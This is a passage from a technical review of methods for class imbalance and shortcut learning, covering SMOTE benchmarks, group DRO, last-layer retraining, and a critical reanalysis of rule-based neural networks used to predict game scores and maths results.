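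*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, examined 76 papers, 37 of which propose SMOTE or a variant of it. Where a paper printed comparable scores, the proposed method beat SMOTE in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from the methods' inventors. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies, the researchers also chose settings using results on the test data.

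The review adds an independent benchmark of 14 ways of handling imbalance, using six learning algorithms and 110 two-class data sets from 36 sources. SMOTE could run on 106 of the data sets, which gives 636 pairs of data set and algorithm.

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean (square root of the product of the two classes' recalls) | 83.5% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 61.8% |
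| AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC (precision averaged over levels of recall) | 34.3% |

Only G-mean and F1 depend on the threshold. SMOTE therefore made the algorithms predict the positive class more often, but generally did not help them rank positive cases above negative ones. It also made the predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of the 636 pairs. Intharah and colleagues accept that oversampling raises the recall of weaker algorithms at the default threshold. Their benchmark reports G-mean rather than recall, so the evidence for this comes from other studies.

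The researchers found that SMOTE had no advantage over simpler remedies. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, class weights did not differ from SMOTE in AUC, PR-AUC, G-mean or the accuracy of the probabilities. A tuned threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by about 0.04 in G-mean. Part of that lead comes from choosing the threshold to maximise G-mean on the training data. But tuning the threshold also kept the original model's more accurate probabilities.

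None of the six algorithms is a neural network. The closest evidence in the review is an extra test of TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained network for tables, in which SMOTE lowered AUC by a median of 0.017. However, the review also cites a 2019 benchmark of 104 data sets in which four algorithms, including a small neural network, all had a higher average AUC with SMOTE than without it. That benchmark did not test class weights or tuned thresholds, so it is still unclear whether SMOTE helps a small network on tabular data more than those remedies do. There is even less independent evidence on autoencoders and other generators. Intharah and colleagues found only one comparison, which covered ten strategies on 13 data sets, and doing nothing was competitive on most of the data sets.

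Many published gains are explained by information leaking from the test set into training. Of 110 applications that the reviewers read in full, 46 had resampled the whole data set before splitting off a test set. A synthetic training point may then be interpolated from a test example. The review cites more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

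### Why balanced classes keep the shortcut

Class balancing would not change Set A, where the drain predicts the label in 900 of 1,000 images, because its classes are already equal. Suppose a Set C also has unequal classes, with drains in 45 of 50 pneumothorax patients and 95 of the 950 others. SMOTE interpolates between pneumothorax patients, so about 90% of the synthetic patients will have a drain, like the 62-year-old above. If only one of the two real patients has a drain, the synthetic patient gets a fractional value, such as 0.75. An autoencoder trained on the same patients also learns to generate images that mostly contain drains. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, class balancing changes P(y) but not P(a | y, c), the frequency of the drain within each class.

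Balancing can even increase the influence of the shortcut. In Set C, 45 of the 140 patients with a drain (32%) have a pneumothorax, so a network that detects only drains would classify everyone as negative at the default threshold of 50%, with a recall of zero. After SMOTE has raised the number of cases to 950, about 90% of the images with a drain are cases, and the same network classifies every image with a drain as positive. On new patients with the original class mix, its recall is then 90% and its precision 32%, but it still cannot recognise a collapsed lung. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% instead would have had the same effect.

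Breaking the correlation requires balancing the combinations of label and shortcut, which researchers call groups. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) finds in a mathematical model that generated data reduce a spurious correlation if they balance these groups.

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark by Sagawa and colleagues, shows the difference. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and the background matched the bird's habitat in 95% of the training images. The first row below gives their counts, and the other two rows are calculated from those counts.

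| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Background alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 95% |
| Classes undersampled | about 1,057 | about 56 | 56 | 1,057 | 95% |
| Groups undersampled | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 50% |

Group undersampling removes the correlation but keeps only 224 of 4,795 images. Oversampling the small groups keeps all the data, but the network may memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, which it sees repeatedly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an artificial task that has one true feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. With ordinary training, the model used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. After group undersampling, it used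 the true feature. Group-balanced sampling, which draws all groups equally often without discarding data, also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Average accuracy hides failures on small groups, so researchers calculate accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest value, the worst-group accuracy. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.0% on the Waterbirds test images but a worst-group accuracy of only 63.7%. Their other image task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the network can use gender as a shortcut.

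Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to reduce its loss on the worst group:

minimise over the network's weights: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g

The algorithm gives each group a weight q and repeatedly draws examples from a randomly chosen group. After each draw, it multiplies that group's q by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, rescales all the q's to add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to that group's q. For example, with four equally weighted groups, η = 0.1 and a loss of 2 on waterbirds on land, that group's q rises from 0.25 to about 0.29 in one step. Groups that the network already handles well gradually lose influence.

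Sagawa and colleagues found that this fails if the network can fit all its training data, because then no group has any loss left to reduce. With the usual settings, training accuracy was 100% in every group of CelebA, but worst-group accuracy on test images was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports nearly the same results for group DRO in new runs, with 42.0% under a weak penalty and 85.4% under a strong one.

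### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier first turns a picture into numerical features, usually a few thousand at most, and its last layer then computes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether reliance on spurious correlations comes from the features or the last layer. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but about 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had learned features for both birds and backgrounds, but its last layer relied too much on the background features.

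To fix this, they trained the network in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Only this dataset needs group labels, and they took it from the validation data, which researchers normally keep for choosing settings.

The method can only reweight features the network has already learned. The networks in the Waterbirds experiment were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may have supplied some of the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on images that combine a simple shortcut with a harder true feature. They could still recover the true feature in most cases, but not when the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always agreed with the label and was far simpler than the true feature.

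### Early and recent results

The early results below are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| | Group-balanced sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| | Class undersampling | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| | Class-balanced sampling | 86.1 | 82.9 |
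| | Group-balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| | Group undersampling | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Balancing groups did better than balancing classes on both tasks, as expected from the counts. Class balancing can also do harm. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that oversampling and class weights could collapse during fine-tuning with standard settings, and that class undersampling lowered worst-group accuracy on some data sets.

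The most striking difference in the table is among the three rows for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels even when training does not. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 10.4 for group undersampling and 14.9 for group DRO. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training, but its results also depend on using them to choose settings. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated many times. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, it did no better than ordinary training on these two tasks.

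Group DRO clearly outperformed the other methods only on MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and the next best method reached 69.6%. In this task, a network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut.

The best published figures have since risen only slightly. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists CPT, a 2024 method that uses group labels, at 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, and PDE+EIRep, a 2025 method, at 90.4% and 91.4%. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because 2026 papers give different figures even for the same method on the same dataset. For group DRO on Waterbirds, for example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives 82.2% and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label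 Noise* (2026) gives 90.6%. Some tables also copy old numbers, as in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than last-layer retraining. The paper attributes this to the fact that group DRO uses the whole training set and can change every layer. On one artificial data set, group DRO corrected about half of the errors in the small groups but made the network less accurate on the large ones.

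Methods that need less information still perform worse. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a correction that requires no group labels or retraining. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

Group DRO also needs training examples that break the spurious correlation. When *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* removed every bird on the "wrong" background from the training set, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Reweighting cannot increase the influence of a group that has no training examples. In this case, a correct rule could in principle supply the missing information.

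### What a fair baseline needs

The methods differ in what they ask of the user:

| Method | What the user supplies |
|---|---|
| Class weights, over- and undersampling, SMOTE | Class labels |
| Autoencoder augmentation | Class labels, and enough rare examples to train the autoencoder |
| Tuned threshold | A validation set, and a decision about which errors matter or how many cases staff can follow up |
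| Group balancing, group DRO | A known shortcut, labelled in every training example and in a validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | A known shortcut, labelled in a small set that contains every group |
| Training with rules | Rules, and for some methods labels for the concepts they name |

*ProME* (2026) groups the methods it compares by their access to group labels, so that readers can see the "supervision budget" of each comparison. Rules are also a form of supervision, so comparisons that include them should account for them in the same way. An expert who knows enough to write "ignore the drain" could probably label drains in a few hundred images instead, so the rule-based model should be compared with last-layer retraining on those images. If nobody knows what the shortcut is, methods that need group labels cannot be used in training. A rule about the disease itself then has a clearer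 advantage, though that advantage is hard to test.

For a claim that rules improve accuracy or recall, a fair baseline includes at least the following:

- The same network without rules, with as many trials of its settings and several random starts. If group labels guide the choice of settings for one model, they should do so for the other.
- Class weights and a threshold tuned on validation data. A comparison with SMOTE and autoencoder data alone, as in the game-based study in the next section, leaves out the two cheapest remedies.
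- Resampling after the split, on the training part only, so that every method faces the same untouched test examples.
- AUC as well as recall and precision at a stated threshold, to separate better ranking from a greater readiness to answer "yes".

A claim that rules remove a shortcut requires worst-group accuracy or a shifted test set as well.

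## A game-based study comparing rules with SMOTE and autoencoder data

In *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge*, Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2024) compared a KBANN-style network with a plain deep network and the same deep network trained on SMOTE and autoencoder data. They report that the rule-based network did best on held-out data and was the only one that did not rely on a spurious correlation. The figures in the journal article match those in the 2023 preprint.

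### The game, the players and the rules

AutoThinking is a game that teaches computational thinking, which means working out a solution in steps that a computer could carry out. In the version described by El Mawas, Hooshyar and Yang in *Investigating the Learning Impact of Autothinking Educational Game on Adults* (2020), the player is a mouse in a maze and has to collect 76 cheeses and score points while escaping two cats. To move, the player arranges icons into short programs made of arrows, loops and conditionals, and may write up to 20 programs. Other buttons save a pattern for reuse (a "function"), check a program for errors or simulate it before the mouse moves. The game gives more points for programs that use these concepts and skills than for simple ones.

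The data come from 427 people in Estonia, France, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa who played the third level. The label is the final score, which was high for 364 players and low for 63. Nine features count what each player did: arrows, loops, conditionals, functions, debugging, simulations, collisions with walls, and small and big cheeses collected.

Hooshyar and colleagues supplied three rules, in which CT stands for computational thinking:

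```
final_score  if  CT_concepts and CT_skills
CT_concepts  if  conditional and loop
CT_skills    if  debug and simulation and function
```

The rules do not mention cheese, arrows or walls. They are also much too strict if each condition means using the feature at least once. Players used functions 0.6 times on average, so at least 40% never used one. The rules would classify all of those players as low scorers, but only 15% of players had a low score. As with the promoter rules, training therefore had to loosen the rules before they could predict the label well.

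### The four models

The rule-based model, called NSAI in the paper, follows the KBANN procedure and has five hidden units. Two are CT_concepts and CT_skills, and the other three, called heads, are added units with no assigned meaning. Each hidden unit receives links from all nine features, so the network has 50 links and six thresholds.

The plain network has two hidden layers of 50 units. If that means 50 units in each layer, it has about 3,150 weights and biases, more than 50 times as many as the rule-based model. The two models therefore differ in size and shape as well as in their use of rules. Towell and Shavlik ran a control in which KBANN's layout started with random weights. The same control here would show whether a small network does equally well without rules.

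The other two models are the plain network trained on data in which extra low scorers make the classes equal. These records were generated by SMOTE for one model and, for the other, by an autoencoder that compresses each player's record to two numbers. Two numbers can preserve only the broadest patterns among the features.

### Published results and reconstructed counts

The published results, in percent, are:

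| Model | Accuracy | Recall, high | Recall, low | Precision, high | Precision, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 83.53 | 85.81 | 75.00 | 93.65 | 54.55 |
| With SMOTE | 82.35 | 85.51 | 68.75 | 92.19 | 52.38 |
| With autoencoder data | 83.53 | 86.00 | 68.75 | 92.31 | 55.00 |
| Rule-based model | 84.71 | 86.00 | 81.00 | 95.00 | 57.00 |

The table gives no counts, but the percentages fit a test set of 85 players, a fifth of the total, with 16 low scorers and 69 high scorers. On that assumption, one can reconstruct the number of players behind each figure:

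| Model | Low scorers found (of 16) | High scorers labelled low (of 69) | Correct in total (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12 | 10 | 71 |
| With SMOTE | 11 | 10 | 70 |
| With autoencoder data | 11 | 9 | 71 |
| Rule-based model | 13 | 10 | 72 |

These counts reproduce every accuracy and precision in the published table, allowing for rounding, but not two of the recalls for high scorers. The plain network's 59 of 69 is 85.51%, not the published 85.81%, and the autoencoder version's 60 of 69 is 86.96%, not 86.00%. Both are probably errors in the table, since the precisions agree with the counts. A test set of 170 players is unlikely, because although doubling every count would give the same percentages, every count would have to be even.

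A program that always predicted "high" would be right for 69 of the 85 players, or 81.2%. The most accurate model is right for three more players.

### What a difference of one player can show

The rule-based model found 13 of the 16 low scorers and the plain network found 12, with the same number of false alarms. The difference between their recalls, 81% and 75%, is therefore one player. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion in a small sample, runs from about 57% to 93% for the rule-based model, 51% to 90% for the plain network, and 44% to 86% for the two oversampled versions, which each found 11.

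All four models were tested on the same players, so the coin-toss comparison from the promoter test is more sensitive than comparing these ranges. If the rule-based model found the same 12 low scorers as the plain network and one more, its lead amounts to a single coin toss. A lead of two players over SMOTE would occur one time in four if the models were equally good. Even a perfect model could not have settled the question with this test set, because it would have led the plain network by only four low scorers, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

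Different random starting weights could also change the result for one player. Hooshyar and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the other nine tenths, but their results table covers only the single test set.

The evidence against oversampling is just as weak. The SMOTE version correctly classified only one fewer low scorer than the plain network, and the autoencoder version one fewer low scorer but one more high scorer. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that SMOTE slightly lowered performance because the synthetic data had a different distribution from the test data. More surprisingly, neither method made the network predict "low" more often. The plain network predicted it for 22 players, the SMOTE version for 21 and the autoencoder version for 20.

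The networks' extreme confidence may explain this. The paper lists three low scorers whom the plain network classified as high, each with a probability of 1.000. To round to 1.000, a probability must be at least 0.9995, which means odds of about 2,000 to 1. In the reconstructed training set of 295 high and 47 low scorers, balancing the classes should shift the odds by a factor of about six, far too little to change these predictions. A modest change of threshold would not have corrected these errors either. The comparison still lacks the class weights, tuned threshold and AUC that a fair baseline needs.

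### Cheese in the training and test data

The claim about spurious correlations concerns small cheeses. Hooshyar and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature correlates with a high final score. The first five features in the table appear in the rules.

| Feature | Average per player | Training data | With SMOTE | With autoencoder data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.00 | 0.107 | 0.203 | 0.154 | 0.175 |
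| Loop | 6.66 | 0.164 | 0.295 | 0.239 | 0.250 |
| Debug | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| Simulation | 2.92 | 0.194 | 0.343 | 0.189 | 0.284 |
| Function | 0.60 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.233 |
| Small cheese | 63.38 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.807 | 0.632 |
| Big cheese | 1.60 | 0.728 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.445 |
| Arrow | 82.05 | 0.322 | 0.412 | 0.510 | 0.255 |
| Hitting a wall | 6.19 | −0.310 | −0.230 | −0.122 | −0.003 |

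Small cheese has by far the strongest correlation in the training data, and SMOTE appears to make it stronger still. That increase follows almost entirely from balancing the classes. The correlation between a count and a yes/no label is called the point-biserial correlation, and its formula is:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average counts for high and low scorers, s is the standard deviation over all players, and p is the share of high scorers. If the count varies equally within both classes, the formula can also be written as:

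r² / (1 − r²) = p(1 − p) × D²

D is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. In the reconstructed training set, p is 295/342, so p(1 − p) is about 0.119. With a correlation of 0.887, the left-hand side is 3.69, so D² is about 31. Balancing the classes raises p(1 − p) to 0.25 and doesn't change D. The right-hand side then becomes 7.8 and r rises to 0.94, close to the reported 0.942.

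The same calculation predicts 0.84 for big cheese, where the paper reports 0.858. SMOTE therefore raised the correlation by making the classes equal in size, not by strengthening the link between cheese and score within the data. The low scorers it added were much like the existing ones. In the autoencoder data, the correlation is 0.807, which is lower than in the original data despite the balancing, and D falls from about 5.6 to 2.7. Weakening the link in this way did not help the network find more low scorers.

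The correlation between cheese and score drops from 0.887 in the training data to 0.632 in the test data, and the share of low scorers does not explain this drop. That share is slightly larger in the test set, which by itself would raise the correlation to about 0.91. Cheese therefore predicted the score less well among the test players, so the test set provides a mild distribution shift.

That shift happened to favour the rules. Four of the five features in the rules correlate more strongly with the score in the test data than in the training data, and all four features outside the rules correlate less strongly. Among the features in the rules, the correlation for functions changed most, from 0.011 to 0.233. The test set has only 16 low scorers, so a few unusual players can change these figures a lot, and another split could favour the plain network. Repeating the comparison over many splits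 would show how much of the rule-based model's small lead is due to this particular split.

### Whether cheese is a shortcut at all

Hooshyar and colleagues call the correlation spurious because collecting cheese does not require computational thinking. A player can steer the mouse with arrows alone, avoid the cats by luck, collect many small cheeses and get a high score. This is a good reason to distrust cheese as a measure of skill. But it also suggests that collecting cheese helps produce a high score, and the final score is the label the networks learned to predict.

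If collecting cheese adds to the score, it helps determine the label, so its correlation with the score is not spurious. It would be spurious for a different label, such as "understands computational thinking". El Mawas and colleagues describe a game in which players aim to collect cheese but earn extra points for programs that use the right concepts, which suggests that the score reflects both cheese collection and computational thinking. *A Comparative Study on Game-Score Prediction Models Using Computational Thinking Education Game Data* (2021) also treats the AutoThinking score as a reflection of computational thinking. It compares four methods for predicting the score and finds that linear regression, which adds up weighted features, performs best. That would be expected if the score is largely a sum of points for events in the game.

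The distinction changes what the test results can show. A network that stopped using cheese would judge skill better but might predict scores less accurately. Since the test labels are also scores, its test results would then be worse. In the pneumothorax example, by contrast, a drain plays no part in whether the diagnosis is true, and a network that ignores drains performs better on a test set without the correlation.

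A better test would need a measure of skill that does not come from the game. El Mawas and colleagues used one in a small trial with 12 master's students, who answered seven questions on computational thinking before and after playing. Researchers could train a model on game scores, then test it on players who had also answered such questions. If the rules had taught the model to recognise skill, its predictions should match those players' test results better than the plain network's.

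### What LIME found in the plain networks

Hooshyar and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to find out what the three networks without rules relied on. LIME makes many altered copies of one player's features and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The weights show which features push the network's output up or down for feature values close to that player's.

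Small cheese ranked first in the overall LIME results for all three networks. The plain network also gave weight to arrows, wall collisions and big cheese, little to conditionals and simulations, and none to loops or functions. The two networks trained on oversampled data relied next on arrows and also gave no weight to loops.

These results make it plausible that the networks relied heavily on cheese, as expected from a correlation of 0.887. They are weaker evidence that the networks ignored loops and functions. *Evaluating the Explainers*, a 2022 comparison of explanation methods for models that predict students' success in online courses, found that the importance of features depended much more on the choice of method than on the course. LIME differed most from the other methods because it selects only a few features, so a weight of zero may mean only that LIME left a feature out. In a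 later paper, *Towards responsible AI for education*, Hooshyar and colleagues list unreliable explanations of black-box models among the problems in their field.

Hooshyar and colleagues also examine individual mistakes. The three low scorers whom the plain network classified as high had collected 70, 61 and 67 small cheeses, close to the average of 63 for all players. LIME gave small cheese a weight of about 0.46 in favour of "high" and arrows about 0.20. They conclude that these two features account for almost two-thirds of the total importance, but this leaves out the features that counted against "high". One of these, wall collisions, had a weight of −0.58, larger in size than that of cheese. Cheese and arrows account for about 47% of the total when the sizes of all four listed weights are added.

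The three examples are all low scorers classified as high. By the reconstructed counts, the plain network made four errors of this kind and also classified ten high scorers as low. The rule-based model also classified ten high scorers as low, so if relying on cheese caused these errors too, the rules did not reduce their number. All three networks without rules misclassified the same two of the listed players. The rule-based model's answers for those two players would test more directly whether the rules helped.

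### What the extracted rules contain

For the rule-based model, Hooshyar and colleagues turned the trained network back into rules. The rule for the output, with rounded weights, is:

```
high score  if  2.42 × (number of head2 and head3 that are active)
              + 1.77 × head1
              + 2.00 × CT_skills
              + 0.83 × CT_concepts   >  4.64
```

This follows the usual notation for such extracted rules, in which a group of units contributes its weight once for each active member. The five hidden units have similar rules of their own, with these thresholds and weights:

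| Unit | Threshold | Weights on features in the rules | Small cheese | Big cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT_concepts | 4.61 | Conditional 3.00, loop 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| CT_skills | 8.52 | Debug 2.63, simulation 2.34, function 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| head1 | 2.28 | Function −0.44, others between −0.07 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| head2 | 2.88 | Function −0.44, others −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| head3 | 2.87 | Function −0.44, others between −0.09 and −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

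Hooshyar and colleagues interpret these rules as evidence that the network learned the causal relationships they had supplied. The largest weights in CT_concepts are on conditionals and loops, and those in CT_skills are on debugging, simulation and functions. The researchers suggest that the heads represent other skills. They also conclude that skills matter more than concepts for the final score, because CT_skills has a larger weight in the output. They offer this as an example of how data can refine an expert's rules.

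The two named units kept the features that the rules gave them, but the output no longer follows the first of the three rules. If CT_concepts and CT_skills are both active and the heads are not, the sum is 2.83, well below the threshold, and the answer is "low". If only head2 and head3 are active, the sum is 4.83 and the answer is "high". The three heads supply 70% of the total weight, and big cheese has the largest weight in each of them. In the heads, the use of functions also counts against a high score, whereas in the expert's rules it is a sign of skill.

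Training appears to have weakened the expert's rules. If the study used Towell and Shavlik's usual starting weight of 4, the link from CT_skills to the output lost half its strength and the link from CT_concepts lost about four-fifths. The added units, whose links KBANN normally starts near zero, gained the largest weights in the output. Features outside the rules can return to a KBANN network through such units, which here respond mainly to cheese.

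The small weights on small cheese can also mislead, because a feature's influence depends on its value as well as its weight. On average, players collected 63 small cheeses but debugged less than once. If the network received these raw counts, the small cheeses would add 15.5 to the sum for CT_concepts, more than three times its threshold.

It is uncertain whether the model received raw counts, but the printed rules make little sense on the two most common alternative scales. If every feature ran from 0 to 1, neither the heads nor CT_skills could become active, and the rules would classify every player as low. If each feature had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only players with the maximum of four big cheeses could be classified as high. The actual model classified about 62 of the 85 test players as high.

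One can apply the printed rules to raw counts for an invented player who relies on luck. This player places 82 arrows, hits a wall six times, collects 63 small cheeses and two big ones, and never uses a loop, conditional, function, simulation or debugging.

| Unit | Sum with cheese | Sum without cheese | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT_concepts | 10.0 | −5.6 | 4.61 |
| CT_skills | 12.7 | −1.2 | 8.52 |
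| head1 | 3.0 | −4.4 | 2.28 |
| head2 | 3.8 | −4.0 | 2.88 |
| head3 | 5.1 | −2.7 | 2.87 |

All five units are active with the cheese, giving the answer "high", and inactive without it, giving "low". Even the units named after concepts and skills are active for a player who has the cheese but has shown neither. Hooshyar and colleagues use this kind of player to explain why cheese is a misleading feature. The calculation applies to the printed rules, which only approximate the network, but those rules are also the paper's main evidence that the network avoided the shortcut.

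The paper judges the three networks without rules using LIME and the fourth using extracted rules, so the evidence differs between models. LIME works with any model, so it could have covered all four. A more direct check would be to change only the number of cheeses in each test player's record and count how many of each model's answers change. This would need no new data, and it would show whether the rules had reduced the model's reliance on cheese, regardless of how well cheese measures skill.

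### The limitations that the study states

Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single data set and did not try other kinds of deep network. They propose testing the approach on other educational tasks, including ones that follow learners over time, and trying other ways to put educational knowledge into a network. They also want to find out how well the approach works in real classrooms. The group has since taken up the first proposal with a comparison on maths tests in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (2025).

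## Two later studies on maths tests and knowledge tracing

Two later studies by the group behind the game study tested rule-based networks on school maths results and on pupils' answers to online exercises. Both report much larger gains in recall than the game study, where the gain amounted to one extra player. The rules may have helped the networks tell weaker pupils from stronger ones, or may only have made the networks more likely to predict a poor result.

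### Predicting Grade 7 maths from Grade 3 measures

*Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* uses data on 453 pupils from 33 Estonian schools. In 2018, when they were in Grade 3, the pupils took a computer-based assessment of how they learn. It covered motivation, cognition (such as attention and memory), metacognition (how pupils judge their own learning) and what they had learnt by the end of the session. Four years later they sat the national maths test, which has 31 tasks on factual and procedural knowledge and 17 on conceptual knowledge. The models use the Grade 3 measures and the pupil's gender to predict whether the pupil's score on each set of tasks was low or high.

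The researchers defined "low" in two ways. A cut at the average gives classes of similar size, with 205 low and 248 high performers in factual knowledge. A cut at the lowest quarter gives 125 low and 328 high performers.

The rules have two levels, as in the game study. In outline:

```
high_score  if  metacognition and cognition and motivation and learnt_knowledge
cognition   if  attention and memorised_words and scientific_thinking and ...   (seven conditions)
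```

The other three constructs have similar rules. Because the rules use measures from all four areas, they do little to select features and mainly specify how the network should group them. KBANN added one unit, head1, with no assigned meaning.

One of the six other methods in the comparison is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which has about 3,600 weights and biases and was trained on data from some 350 pupils. The paper mentions dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random units during training, only for the rule-based network. As in the game study, the two networks therefore differ in more than their use of rules.

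### Results with balanced and imbalanced classes

The tables show results on the test pupils in percent. Recall and precision are those for low performers.

With classes of similar size:

| Method | Factual: AUC | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Conceptual: AUC | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 53 | 63 | 46 | 61 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 56 |
| Rule induction | 65 | 67 | 46 | 70 | 51 | 56 | 49 | 56 |
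| Random forest | 67 | 63 | 56 | 60 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 63 |
| Logistic regression | 70 | 64 | 54 | 61 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 61 |
| Bayesian network | 70 | 67 | 41 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 69 | 54 |
| Neural network | 64 | 64 | 66 | 59 | 67 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| Rule-based network | 66 | 66 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

With low performers in the minority:

| Method | Factual: AUC | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Conceptual: AUC | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
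|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73 | 78 | 48 | 67 | 68 | 74 | 8 | 67 |
| Rule induction | 69 | 76 | 32 | 62 | 54 | 74 | 24 | 54 |
| Random forest | 78 | 76 | 16 | 80 | 68 | 74 | 16 | 57 |
| Logistic regression | 75 | 74 | 32 | 67 | 65 | 69 | 48 | 54 |
| Bayesian network | 75 | 78 | 36 | 69 | 62 | 72 | 12 | 50 |
| Neural network | 76 | 76 | 32 | 62 | 68 | 69 | 16 | 36 |
| Rule-based network | 79 | 84 | 68 | 71 | 71 | 68 | 76 | 45 |

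The logistic regression rows contain errors. In the first table, logistic regression has 64% accuracy on factual knowledge, but its recall is 54% for low performers and 48% for high performers. This is impossible because accuracy always lies between the two recalls.

The paper gives no counts, but a test set of 91 pupils, a fifth of the total, fits the published figures for both networks. On that assumption, one can reconstruct what each network did:

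| Test | Low performers | Rule-based: found | False alarms | Correct in total | Neural network: found | False alarms | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, factual | 41 | 29 | 19 | 60 | 27 | 19 | 58 |
| Balanced, conceptual | 45 | 31 | 14 | 63 | 29 | 17 | 58 |
| Imbalanced, factual | 25 | 17 | 7 | 76 | 8 | 5 | 69 |
| Imbalanced, conceptual | 25 | 19 | 23 | 62 | 4 | 7 | 63 |

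With balanced classes, the rule-based network found only two more low performers than the neural network in each test. With imbalanced classes, it found 17 of 25 on factual knowledge, where the neural network found 8, and 19 on conceptual knowledge, where the neural network found 4. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. Suppose the rule-based network found the same 8 pupils as the neural network on factual knowledge, plus nine more. If the two networks were equally good, the probability of all nine differences favouring the rule-based one would be 1 in 512, the same as getting nine heads in nine coin tosses.

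In the factual comparison, the neural network and rule induction have identical accuracy, precision and recall for both low and high performers. The two methods may have found the same number of pupils by coincidence, but a copying error is also possible.

On conceptual knowledge, the rule-based network found 15 more low performers than the neural network but also raised 16 more false alarms. It flagged 42 pupils as low performers, 23 of them wrongly, while the neural network flagged 11. The rule-based network's accuracy was 68%, below the 73% that a program would achieve by calling everyone a high performer. A school might accept the additional false alarms if extra help is cheap, but it could also raise recall, again with more false alarms, by lowering the threshold of an ordinary network.

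### A changed operating point

A model's operating point is its balance between missed cases and false alarms, which depends on the threshold for a "yes". The researchers kept the threshold at 0.5 for every method so that results would be comparable across studies. They also chose not to resample the data, reasoning that undersampling would waste scarce data and oversampling would distort the real distribution.

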